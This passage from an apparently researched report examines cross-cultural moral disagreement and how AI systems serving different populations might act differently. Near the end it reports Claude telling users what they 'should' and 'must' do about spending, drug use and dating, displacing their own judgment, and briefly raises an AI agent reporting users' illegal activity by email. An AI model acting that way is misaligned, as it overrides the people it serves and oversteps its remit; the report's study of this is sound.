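| Group | Someone is hurt | Wrong everywhere | Wrong everywhere, harmless but bothersome cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer adults | 40% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, students | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer adults | 51% | 64% | 79% |
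| Porto Alegre, students | 35% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, poorer adults | 34% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, students | 28% | 14% | 10% |

The differences between the groups did not shrink in the last column, although they should have if the groups disagreed because they had different beliefs about victims. The gap between the classes stayed almost the same in Recife and Philadelphia, and grew from 35 to 51 points in Porto Alegre. The gap between Recife's poorer adults and Philadelphia's students grew from 56 to 66 points.

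Class mattered much more than country. Averaged over the three cities, poorer adults called 66% of the acts wrong everywhere and students 23%, while city averages ranged from about 39% in Philadelphia to 48% in Recife. The children's answers also differed by class, but varied more by city than the adults' did.

People in different groups also seemed to judge on different grounds. Four groups mostly tolerated the acts: the students in all three cities and Philadelphia's richer children. In these groups, 66% of verdicts on whether an act was wrong everywhere matched whether the participant saw a victim, and 55% matched whether the act bothered them. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, 56% of verdicts matched whether the participant saw a victim, and 70% matched whether the act bothered them.

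This is probably the best evidence of a basic disagreement, but it has gaps. The reported statistics imply that about a quarter of the adults had no story left once the researchers removed those that the adults themselves considered harmful or inoffensive. In Philadelphia all the students were White and all the poorer adults were Black, so class is hard to separate from race there, although everyone in the Porto Alegre groups was White. The interviewers also asked only about harm, so they would miss other factual beliefs, such as the belief that God forbids eating dogs. Such beliefs did not come up often, since only 12% of the adults' reasons mentioned sin, disgust, human dignity or the natural order, and most of those concerned the chicken.

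### Who can be a victim

The psychologist Kurt Gray rejects the idea of a harmless wrong. According to his theory of dyadic morality, people condemn an act to the extent that they see someone deliberately hurting a vulnerable victim. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* illustrates this with an invented verb. Readers of the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" condemn the man without knowing what he did.

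In Gray's theory, people perceive harm in degrees. Participants in Haidt's study may have told the interviewer that nobody was hurt and still felt the act was somewhat harmful. In a 2022 study, Nicolas Restrepo Ochoa asked Americans to rate acts for both harm and immorality. The two ratings were closely correlated, even for acts that seem objectively harmless.

Moral foundations theorists interpret such results differently. They argue, in The Psychologist's summary, that people reach a verdict on other grounds and then mention harm to justify it. Haidt and colleagues cite experiments in which people refused juice that had contained a cockroach even after learning that the insect was sterile, so fear of germs was not their real reason. One child in the 1993 study condemned the woman with the flag and then hesitantly suggested that the rag might clog the drain.

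Both accounts predict that people will see harm in what they condemn, so a correlation can't show which account is right. If people condemn acts because they see harm in them, many disputes may rest on different beliefs about who is harmed rather than different basic principles. But if people see harm in acts because they already condemn them, correcting those beliefs might not change their moral judgments.

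Jesse Graham, one of the moral foundations theorists, asked in 2015 how people who all judge by harm could disagree so much about politics. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues answer that liberals and conservatives make different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable. In one of their studies, 400 Americans judged six acts. Liberals tended to condemn detaining undocumented immigrants for long periods, refusing to serve a gay couple and removing environmental protections. Conservatives tended to condemn burning the American flag, defacing a Bible and firing two state troopers for using excessive force on an aggressive teenager. Participants also rated how vulnerable each target was to harm, mistreatment and victimization.

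Conservatism had a standardised effect of −0.47 on condemning the first three acts and 0.39 on condemning the other three. These effects shrank to −0.29 and 0.26 when the researchers took assumptions about vulnerability into account. Those assumptions therefore statistically accounted for a little over a third of the political difference, leaving the rest unexplained.

*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues), the later version of the research, reports that perceived vulnerability usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the moral foundations did. It covers 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to the University at Buffalo (2026). Liberals tended to see some groups as very vulnerable and others as hardly vulnerable at all, whereas conservatives saw everyone as at roughly similar risk. PsyPost's *New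 psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* adds that both sides considered marginalised groups and the environment most at risk, so on that point they differ only in degree.

The researchers also report that experimentally changing people's assumptions about vulnerability changed their moral judgments. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that such assumptions cause moral judgments and are not just rationalisations of them.

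Judgments of vulnerability are partly moral, however. "Mistreatment" means wrongful treatment, so someone who thinks it is just to detain immigrants has a reason to rate them as less vulnerable, whatever that person believes about conditions at the border. The ratings may therefore contain some of the moral disagreement they are supposed to explain.

The Bible and the flag are the hardest cases for the theory. In a study of 396 people, participants rated these objects 2.4 out of 5 for vulnerability, compared with 4.6 for babies and young children and 1.4 for a frying pan and a block of concrete. But they rated the Bible and the flag only 1.4 for being alive or having a mind, barely above the pan and the concrete. More conservative participants gave higher ratings on both measures, but belief that the objects were alive accounted for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and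 perceived vulnerability. Most people who object to defacing a Bible probably don't think that the book suffers. They might think that God does, or that a sacred object deserves respect even if no one is hurt. The second view would differ in basic principle from the view that only victims matter.

Other experiments suggest that liberals and conservatives differ in more than whom they see as victims. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* describes two studies that varied which political group the moral questions concerned. When the group was conservative, conservatives in one study showed more concern about care than liberals did, which reverses the usual pattern and suggests partisanship. But when the group was moderate, conservatives still gave more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers concluded that partisanship and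 real differences in moral concern both play a part.

Gray's side replies that the foundations are not distinct concerns. Womick and colleagues point out that scores for loyalty and authority correlated at 0.88 in the original research on the questionnaire. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* makes a similar case about purity. On one view it discusses, everyone understands defilement, but conservatives tend to see it in sexual acts and liberals in pollution.

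Even if Gray is right about how people think, basic disagreement could be common. Two people could agree on every detail of how an embryo develops, and both judge only by harm, yet disagree about whether anyone can wrong a four-week-old embryo. They would share a way of making moral judgments but not a view of whose interests count. All participants in Womick's research lived in the United States, so it is unknown whether assumptions about vulnerability explain any of the differences between countries.

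### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry looks for principles that every society shares. He proposes that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and predicts that people everywhere will approve of the seven kinds of behaviour in the table below.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is it good to cooperate?*, tested the prediction on ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of societies they have lived in. They chose 60 societies from every major region, from hunter-gatherers to modern states, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers and an independent coder recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad.

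| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Reciprocity | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Bravery | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 15% |

The coders found 962 moral judgments of these behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, an island society in the Pacific, where one source described open theft as admirable because it showed dominance. Seven other passages showed that the Chuuk valued respect for property. The low figures in the table do not mean that the remaining societies disapproved, because the ethnographers may not have mentioned the subject. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had more of the seven values on record.

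Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count relevant words. They began with 371 words and phrases for the seven virtues and 148 for the corresponding vices, expanded the lists with a database of related words, and removed irrelevant suggestions. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in all regions, with minor variations by region and by how people obtained their food. The study checked the earlier result on many more societies, but it used the same archive and the same theory. Word counts also don't reliably distinguish descriptions of approval, disapproval and dispute.

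Both studies are strong evidence against the claim that some societies reject family loyalty or courage. But each of the seven categories is broad enough to include rules that conflict. Reciprocity covered both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that demands vengeance and one that demands forgiveness would both count as approving of it. Fairness covered both equal shares and shares according to contribution, a distinction that researchers later built into the moral foundations questionnaire. Respect for property counted even if it applied only within one's own group.

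Universal approval also leaves open which value comes first when two conflict. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, all compatible with approving of all seven. Two societies with opposite rankings would agree about each behaviour on its own but disagree whenever any two conflicted. For example, an employee who is unsure whether to report a colleague's petty theft has to choose between respect for property and loyalty to the group, and two AI systems that value both could give the employee opposite advice.

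Curry and colleagues found 18 further passages in which the values conflicted, half of them about family and group. They had the impression that societies differed over whether to put family above the group, and revenge above group solidarity, but they could not test this with the records they had. They also hold that people condemn a cooperative act only when it prevents some greater form of cooperation. This explains the theft on Chuuk, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any exception could be a conflict between two kinds of cooperation.

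A little evidence suggests that cultures share some priorities. Curry's team cites a 1976 survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found general agreement on how offences ranked and how severely the authorities should punish them. But ranking theft against robbery does not show how people weigh conflicting duties, such as loyalty to a brother who has stolen something and the duty to report him.

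The seven behaviours also leave out the subjects on which countries differ most. Curry and colleagues list chastity, fidelity and some forms of purity among the matters their theory has yet to explain. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting disgust. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether frameworks of this kind capture the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. The paper instead looks for categories in traditional lists of acts thought to bring divine punishment.

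### Which disagreements are basic

No study has proved that two whole populations disagree at the level of basic principle. The strongest candidate for such a disagreement is the dispute over whether an act can be wrong just because it is disgusting or disrespectful. In Haidt's study, many people condemned private acts that they said hurt nobody, and many others did not, so different beliefs about whether anyone was harmed are unlikely to explain the disagreement. This evidence is stronger for a basic difference between social classes than for one between countries.

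The rule about widows and fish is the clearest example of a disagreement that rests on factual belief. Local circumstances may also explain part of the variation in how small-scale societies judge accidents. In American politics, assumptions about vulnerability account for a share of the disagreement, but factual beliefs about vulnerability contribute at most that share, because the vulnerability ratings are partly moral judgments.

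The largest gaps between countries are on homosexuality and abortion. Whether these disagreements are basic is unknown, because none of the experiments compared the countries that differ most. Religious affiliation alone does not explain the gaps, since Christians in Nigeria and Sweden also disagree sharply about abortion. Either these Christians believe very different things about God and the foetus, or they weigh the same beliefs differently. Their disagreement would be basic only in the second case.

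## What different populations ask of AI and how models represent them

People's moral views on an act don't settle what they want an AI system to do when the subject comes up. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong may still want an AI system to tell a pregnant woman where the nearest clinic is, while people with no objection to abortion may dislike a system that offers opinions about it. Several teams have asked people directly what they want from AI systems. Others have tested whether a language model can represent a population by predicting its answers. If models predict badly, AI systems serving populations that disagree could still behave alike.

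### Choosing between answers

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose, including ones that people in their country disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

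No model came first most of the time. The one that Americans chose most often came first 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance if it always faced three others. Preferences also seemed to vary by region. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

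It is hard to say how much of this disagreement was moral. Participants marked down refusals and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", but such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The rest could reflect moral views, accuracy, taste or mood.

Participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness, which 49% asked for, was the only quality requested by more than a quarter of them, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the model to state unpopular views. They were divided over safety restrictions and over how human a model should seem. Many also distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request.

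When Kirk's team asked participants how important various qualities were in an AI system, accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged only 54, with answers varying widely. Many people apparently don't care much whether an AI system shares their values.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used larger and more representative samples, surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as one from a user struggling with a loss, and showed each participant 20 of them, each with four possible answers. For most requests, two answers represented opposite ends of one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as a religious and a secular reply to the grieving user. The third was balanced, and the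 fourth was the ordinary output of Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

Zhang and colleagues scored a secular choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, then averaged each person's scores. They scored choices between self-expression and survival values the same way. The scores clustered around the balanced answer, so an AI system that gave each country its typical preference might give all five countries much the same balanced answers. But people within each country clearly disagreed, with many in each of the four corners of a map of the two scores.

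Some of the spread within countries is probably chance. Each participant saw about 14 requests on these two axes, or seven per axis if they were divided equally. If someone picked at random among the three scored answers, their score would have a standard deviation of 0.41 for a single choice and 0.41/√7, or 0.15, for the average of seven. About a third of people with no preference would therefore score below 0.35 or above 0.65. The averages also can't distinguish a person who always chose the balanced answer from one who chose the religious and secular replies equally often.

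The same team released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. For more than 2,500 of the requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so other researchers can measure how often two people want the same thing from an AI system.

### Writing rules for AI

AI developers have also asked the public for general rules. The AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The participants cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the 1,127 proposals to 275 by removing duplicate, offensive and irrelevant ones.

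The researchers used a clustering program to sort participants into two groups with similar voting records. These groups are not political parties, and the program looked for a division in opinion, so they may disagree more than two groups defined by age or region would. For each statement, the researchers calculated a consensus score:

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The median score was 0.70, which corresponds to about 84% support in each group if support was equal (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70). The final constitution included only statements that scored about 0.72 or more, so at least about 72% of each group supported each one. Scores went as low as 0.04, but a low score can mean either that the groups disagree or that both reject the statement.

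This is a high level of agreement, but many of the statements were as general as the items in a values survey, such as that the AI should not say racist or sexist things or that it should be as helpful as possible. The procedure did not require people to choose between such principles when they conflict. The moderators also removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so. An AI agent with access to email could, and populations might disagree much more about that rule.

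For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser in a given situation. Almost nine in ten felt that the process represented them well, and about as many considered the outcome fair even if others had not voted their own value the wisest, though people this satisfied with a process can still disagree about the answer.

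OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 sensitive requests. The company then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

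The 80% measures how often people side with the rules, not how often they agree with each other. If it refers to choices between two answers, two people who each side with the rules 80% of the time could agree with each other in 60% to 100% of cases. If their departures from the rules are unrelated, they would agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²).

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons for these rankings. The same participants rated criteria for a good answer and added their own, which produced about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants wanted the AI to avoid religious commentary, to explain the Islamic context and to point out patriarchal power. When a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, they wanted both a clear moral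 objection and a neutral tone.

Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the criteria predicted which new answers people would prefer. A score based on the criteria predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the crowd's combined preference about 75% of the time. The new answers were hard to tell apart because they were rewrites of a single popular one, but the difference between the two figures suggests that individuals often disagreed with the group.

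A crowd's combined preference also depends on who is in the crowd. One parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Hitzig's team distilled the participants' criteria into a short list, which included a rule that the answer should affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones. In Pew's 25-country survey, majorities in six countries condemned homosexuality, so a representative sample in any of them would be unlikely to choose that rule. The researchers acknowledge that the short lists favour the dominant views among their participants. Also, only the person who added a criterion rated it, so a high rating could be one person's opinion.

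All participants in the OpenAI survey could read English, which excludes much of the population in many countries. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some OpenAI-funded teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with greater support for how models behave. Surveys of this kind may therefore overstate agreement with existing AI systems.

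### Why a high correlation can mislead

Asking a model what a population thinks is much cheaper than surveying the population. Researchers usually test the model's answers by having it rate how acceptable various acts are in different countries, then correlating its ratings with national survey averages.

In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) ran this test on 20 models, using 19 acts and 55 countries from the World Values Survey, or 1,045 act-country pairs. The best models came from the generation of Claude 3 Opus, which reached a correlation of 0.90, and GPT-4o, which reached 0.89.

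These figures look like an excellent grasp of moral differences between countries, but a model could get a fairly high score without any. People nearly everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce. Suppose that a model knows only the world average for each act and gives that answer for every country. Its correlation with the survey would be

r = √(variance between acts / total variance)

where the total covers all 1,045 national averages. If half of the variance lies between acts, the model scores 0.71. If 80% does, it scores 0.89. A correlation calculated separately for each act would remove this advantage.

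Correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the countries are. Suppose that 20%, 50% and 80% of people in three countries accept an act, and a model predicts 45%, 50% and 55%. The correlation is 1, even though the model has reduced a gap of 60 points to 10. It would still be 1 if the model predicted 65%, 70% and 75%, which would wrongly show a majority in favour in every country.

The average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. The lower figure could mean the models know less about other regions, but a model that gave Western answers for every country would produce the same pattern.

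The results also depend on the details of the test. One version compares how likely a model is to complete a sentence with "right" or "wrong". On this version, Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.66 in *EvalMORAAL* but only 0.04 in a similar test in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025). Because these results differ so much, neither figure is a safe guide to how well the model represents any population.

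### How much disagreement models lose

Comparing the spread of the models' answers with the spread in the survey is a more direct test. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, used a scale from −1 to 1 and found a variance of 0.075 in the World Values Survey, but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' scores. The standard deviation of the models' scores was therefore about a quarter to a half of the survey's. The models were also more permissive than the survey respondents, with a positive average for every model against a survey average of −0.58, on the side of condemnation.

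These results are weak evidence about current AI systems. The models were versions of GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen with fewer than a billion parameters, tiny even by 2025 standards. Their scores came from word probabilities, which have no natural scale, so converting them to a scale from −1 to 1 may have caused some of the compression.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. He gave them the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire 50 times for each of 19 countries, naming the country in the prompt, and compared their answers with those of real respondents. He concluded that the models flattened moral differences, but the models varied a great deal. Naming a different country made a statistically significant difference to 2 of the 36 items for Mistral 7B, 21 for Llama 3.1 8B and 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These counts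 show only that a model's answers changed, so Qwen's could have changed by too little or in the wrong direction. The larger Qwen model's answers were further from the human answers than the smaller one's.

The models represented Japan worst of any country. Japanese respondents seem reluctant to say that any statement describes them extremely well, so the poor match may reflect how they answer questionnaires more than their moral views.

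Models also understate how much people within a population disagree. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time on average. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time when the researchers put each choice to them 60 times. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought them closer to people's choices and made them express more indecision, but did not fully reproduce the human pattern.

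How much this matters depends on how a system uses people's opinions to make decisions. A system that always follows the majority needs only the majority's choice of patient, but one that acts in proportion to opinion, or declines to decide when people are divided, also needs the share of people who would choose the other patient.

A model that understates the differences between countries can mislead even a system that follows each country's majority. Suppose that 40% of people in the average country condemn an act, and that a model halves every country's distance from that average. For a country where 55% condemn the act, the model would estimate 47.5%, and a system that relied on it would get the majority view wrong. This error would first affect countries with narrow majorities against the world trend. Nigeria and Sweden are so far apart on homosexuality that the model would still show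 them with opposite majorities.

The problem may lie more in models' default answers than in the range of answers they can produce. Zhang and colleagues gave their everyday requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest model scores. When a model answered the same request four times, at least one answer was traditional in only 15% of cases on average. That rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", without naming any values.

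The choice of answers in the training data also affected what models could learn. The researchers tried to train Llama models to favour each end of the two axes. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained models did little better than the originals, but with deliberately varied sets, an AI judge preferred the trained models' answers in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge had chosen the preferred answers in the training data, so the experiment shows that models can learn such differences, but not that real members of a population would recognise their own views in the models' answers.

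### Whether the language of the prompt changes the verdict

A user in Delhi might expect an AI system to reflect Indian views more closely when the conversation is in Hindi. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in six languages. Its current version covers 13 freely downloadable models of up to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 from 2026.

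One test used moral dilemmas that people had judged in each language. The table shows how well the models' verdicts matched those of people judging in the same language, as an F1 score from 0 to 1.

| Language | Match with people's verdicts (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The language clearly changed the models' verdicts but did not reliably bring them closer to the views of its speakers. On a separate set of cases from China, judged by Chinese annotators, the models did best in Russian and slightly better in English than in Chinese.

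The Hindi result looks more like a failure of the models than a different ethical outlook. The models scored about 0.33 in Hindi, which is what a model would score by giving the same verdict every time if the cases were evenly divided between two verdicts.

The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used another AI model to classify the reasoning of Qwen 3.5 27B, and expert review of 40 explanations largely supported the classifications. Qwen reasoned most often about overall consequences in five of the languages, but most often about duty in Hindi. The researchers suggest that the Hindi pattern fits a South Asian emphasis on obligation, but Qwen's verdicts matched those of Hindi speakers so poorly that this could easily be a coincidence.

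Zhang and colleagues found a shift that looks more like adaptation, with some models giving more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. The tilt towards secular and self-expressive answers was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese.

An AI model can act differently in different languages even when the populations it serves agree. Suppose an English speaker and a Hindi speaker would both excuse an employee for breaking a promise in an emergency. A model that reasons poorly in Hindi might condemn the employee in Hindi but not in English. Someone who compared only the model's answers would mistake this for a moral difference between the populations.

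### The same verdict for different reasons

A model may reach the same verdicts as a population for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) tested this with 500 short cases in English. Three people judged each case, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all with the same instructions. Each model matched the human majority in 88–89% of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

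When people and models judged an everyday act wrong, they also chose the relevant principles from a list of ten, which included harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides chose by the number at least one side chose. Overlap averaged 0.35 between people and models, including four smaller models as well as the three leading ones. It averaged 0.42 between pairs of people and 0.69 between the leading models.

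The gap between people and models is smaller than the paper's title suggests, since people who agree on a verdict also often give different reasons. The more striking result is that three models from different companies agreed about reasons far more than the human annotators did. But the annotators came from a pool of only five, so these results may not hold for any larger population.

The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. If they are, they could affect how it judges cases with no close precedent. Two systems might both condemn an employee's theft, one because it harms the company and the other because it breaks a promise. They could disagree about an employee who takes food that the company was about to throw away. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that predicting a population's judgments and applying moral principles correctly are independent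 skills, and that most tests measure only the first.

### Agreement between people or failure of models

When two AI systems serving different populations give the same answer, the populations may agree, or the systems may have failed to represent their disagreement. Comparing the systems' answers with people's answers to the same question in both populations shows which is the case.

Majorities in every country Pew surveyed condemn affairs, so AI systems that follow local majorities should all answer that affairs are wrong. But they should give different answers about homosexuality in Nigeria and Sweden, where majorities disagree with each other.

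Similar answers from two systems are harder to interpret when a user wants help rather than a verdict. People who disagree about religion might all accept a balanced reply to a grieving stranger. The two systems could then correctly give the same reply to users with different beliefs, and no values survey would have predicted it.

Models can also make people look more alike than they are, because participants in preference studies usually choose among answers that models wrote. If all four replies to a grieving user are secular, someone who wanted a religious one has to pick a secular one, and the data will show agreement that doesn't exist. This is a particular concern with PRISM, because its models answered independently and nobody tried to make their answers differ. Zhang and colleagues tried to train a model towards traditional values on PRISM's original answers and largely failed, because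 too few of the answers were traditional. OpenAI's survey avoided some of this problem by generating answers that reflected different opinions, but it could still only include opinions that a model produced.

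## How often AI systems serving different populations would act differently

Even if AI models represented every population's ethics perfectly, two systems serving different populations would often act alike. How often they differed would depend on what people asked them to do and on how each system turned its population's range of opinion into one action.

System divergence is an average over kinds of task, weighted by how common each kind is:

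D = Σ wₖdₖ

Here wₖ is the share of tasks of kind k, and dₖ is the chance that the two systems act differently on such a task. If the systems always agree on 95% of tasks and differ on a fifth of the rest, D is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%.

Both systems need the same weights, or the formula will mix up differences in ethics with differences in what people ask. What people ask can vary a lot between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Religion was a distinct theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. Comparing a Nigerian system with a Brazilian one would therefore give different results depending on which country's questions both had to answer.

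### Three service rules

A system can follow the majority of its population, reproduce the spread of opinion, or follow the individual user. If it reproduces the spread and 70% of people approve of an act, it approves in 70% of cases.

Suppose that a share p of one population approves of an act and a share q of another does. Two majority-following systems always differ if p and q are on opposite sides of 50%, and never differ otherwise. Two systems that reproduce the spread differ whenever one approves and the other does not, which has the probability

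d = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The table's last column shows how often two systems that reproduce the spread would act differently if both served the same population, averaged over the two populations.

| Approval in the two populations | Majority systems differ | Spread-reproducing systems differ | Two spread-reproducing systems serving one population differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 100% | 54% | 45% |
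| 90% and 60% | 0% | 42% | 33% |

The populations are 30 points apart in both rows, yet majority systems always differ in the first row and never differ in the second. The spread-reproducing systems change much less between rows. Most of their disagreement doesn't come from serving different populations, since the gap between the populations adds only 9 percentage points in each row. In general, a gap adds (p − q)², so a 10-point gap would add 1 point.

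Two systems that follow the individual user's views give the same answer when the same person asks them the same question. If a random person from each population asks instead, the answers differ as often as under the spread rule, but each answer fits the views of the person who asked.

An AI system can follow the user's views only if it knows them. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied 308,210 conversations in which Claude's answers required significant interpretation, and found that the user never explicitly stated any value in 54.9% of them. Agents may have even less information about the user's views. Anthropic (2026) reports that a typical chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 exchanges, while a typical session that produces one in Claude Code, its coding agent, has a single human prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*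 (2026) adds that people make most decisions about what to do in such sessions, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. A system designed to follow the user would often have to guess the user's views, and might default to the majority view.

Real systems can also avoid choosing a side. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in the Sunni Muslim tradition that has handled more than 140,000 conversations. Its instructions are to present the main scholarly positions, emphasise any consensus and not declare one legitimate position correct. Two systems with this rule could give identical answers to populations that follow different schools of Islamic law. But the rule is hard to apply perfectly, and on one test the assistant's answers leaned towards the Shafi'i school.

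### What people ask AI systems to do

Most requests involve no moral dispute. Anthropic analyzed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 40% concerned software development and 38% concerned education or careers. Relationships, health, law and government, and society and culture each accounted for less than 8%. Some conversations were counted under more than one subject.

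Explicit requests for moral advice are rarer still. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these conversations, so ethics and spirituality must account for less than the remaining 24%, or less than about 1.4% of all conversations. This figure leaves out general questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, because the study counted only people who asked about their own decisions.

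The share of conversations about relationships varies by platform and by who measures it. *ChatGPT's most searched*, in The Nightly, reports an OpenAI study in which 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations were about relationships and personal reflection. In the *ThoughtTrace* (2026) dataset, 6.2% of conversations were about relationships and 0.3% were about politics and elections.

Claude's own behaviour gives another estimate. Huang's team found that Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3% of the conversations that required interpretation, or about 1.3% of all conversations. Most of these were probably attempts to break Anthropic's rules, and people in many countries might agree that a system should refuse them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that in about 2% of conversations in the December data, Claude's judgments had at least a mild potential to displace the user's own. In the paper's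 examples, Claude told people what they "should" and "must" do about spending, drug use and dating.

A much looser upper limit is 44%, the share of conversations that Huang's team judged to require significant interpretation. Most of these conversations have little to do with moral controversy, and more than half of the values Claude expressed in them were practical or concerned with knowledge, such as clarity and thoroughness.

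Subject labels can miss moral questions and suggest ones that aren't there. One Indian user in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. A classifier would probably label this as a question about relationships, but two populations might well answer it differently. Most questions about a new medicine, by contrast, need the same answer everywhere.

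All these figures describe people who chose to use particular products. Anthropic warns that Claude's users are not a representative sample. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, so English-speaking users are a poor guide to all users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out workplace accounts and the company's coding agent. None of these sources covers military use.

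### Low, middle and high estimates

For tasks that touch contested morals, the chance of acting differently has two parts. The populations' verdicts have to differ, and the difference has to change what the system does. If the systems agree on everything else, then

D = c × t × v

where c is the share of tasks that touch contested morals, t is the share of those in which a different verdict would change the action, and v is the chance that the verdicts differ.

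Pew's 25-country survey can be used to calculate v for AI systems that follow the majority view in their country, as the share of country pairs with opposed majorities. Nine countries have a majority that condemns abortion and 14 have a majority that does not, so 126 of the 300 country pairs (9 × 14), or 42%, have opposed majorities. The share is 15% for divorce and zero for affairs and contraception, and it averages 26% across the nine acts in the survey.

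The spread rule needs a different calculation. If an average share m of people condemn an act, a person from one randomly chosen country and a person from another disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). For two people from the same country, the probability is

2m(1 − m)(1 − ICC)

where ICC is the between-country share. With a share of 26%, as for abortion, compatriots disagree about 74% as often as people from different countries do. Working back from Pew's average gaps and between-country shares, systems that reproduce the spread would give different verdicts in roughly 40% of cases across the nine acts. Two such systems serving the same country would do so in about 33%.

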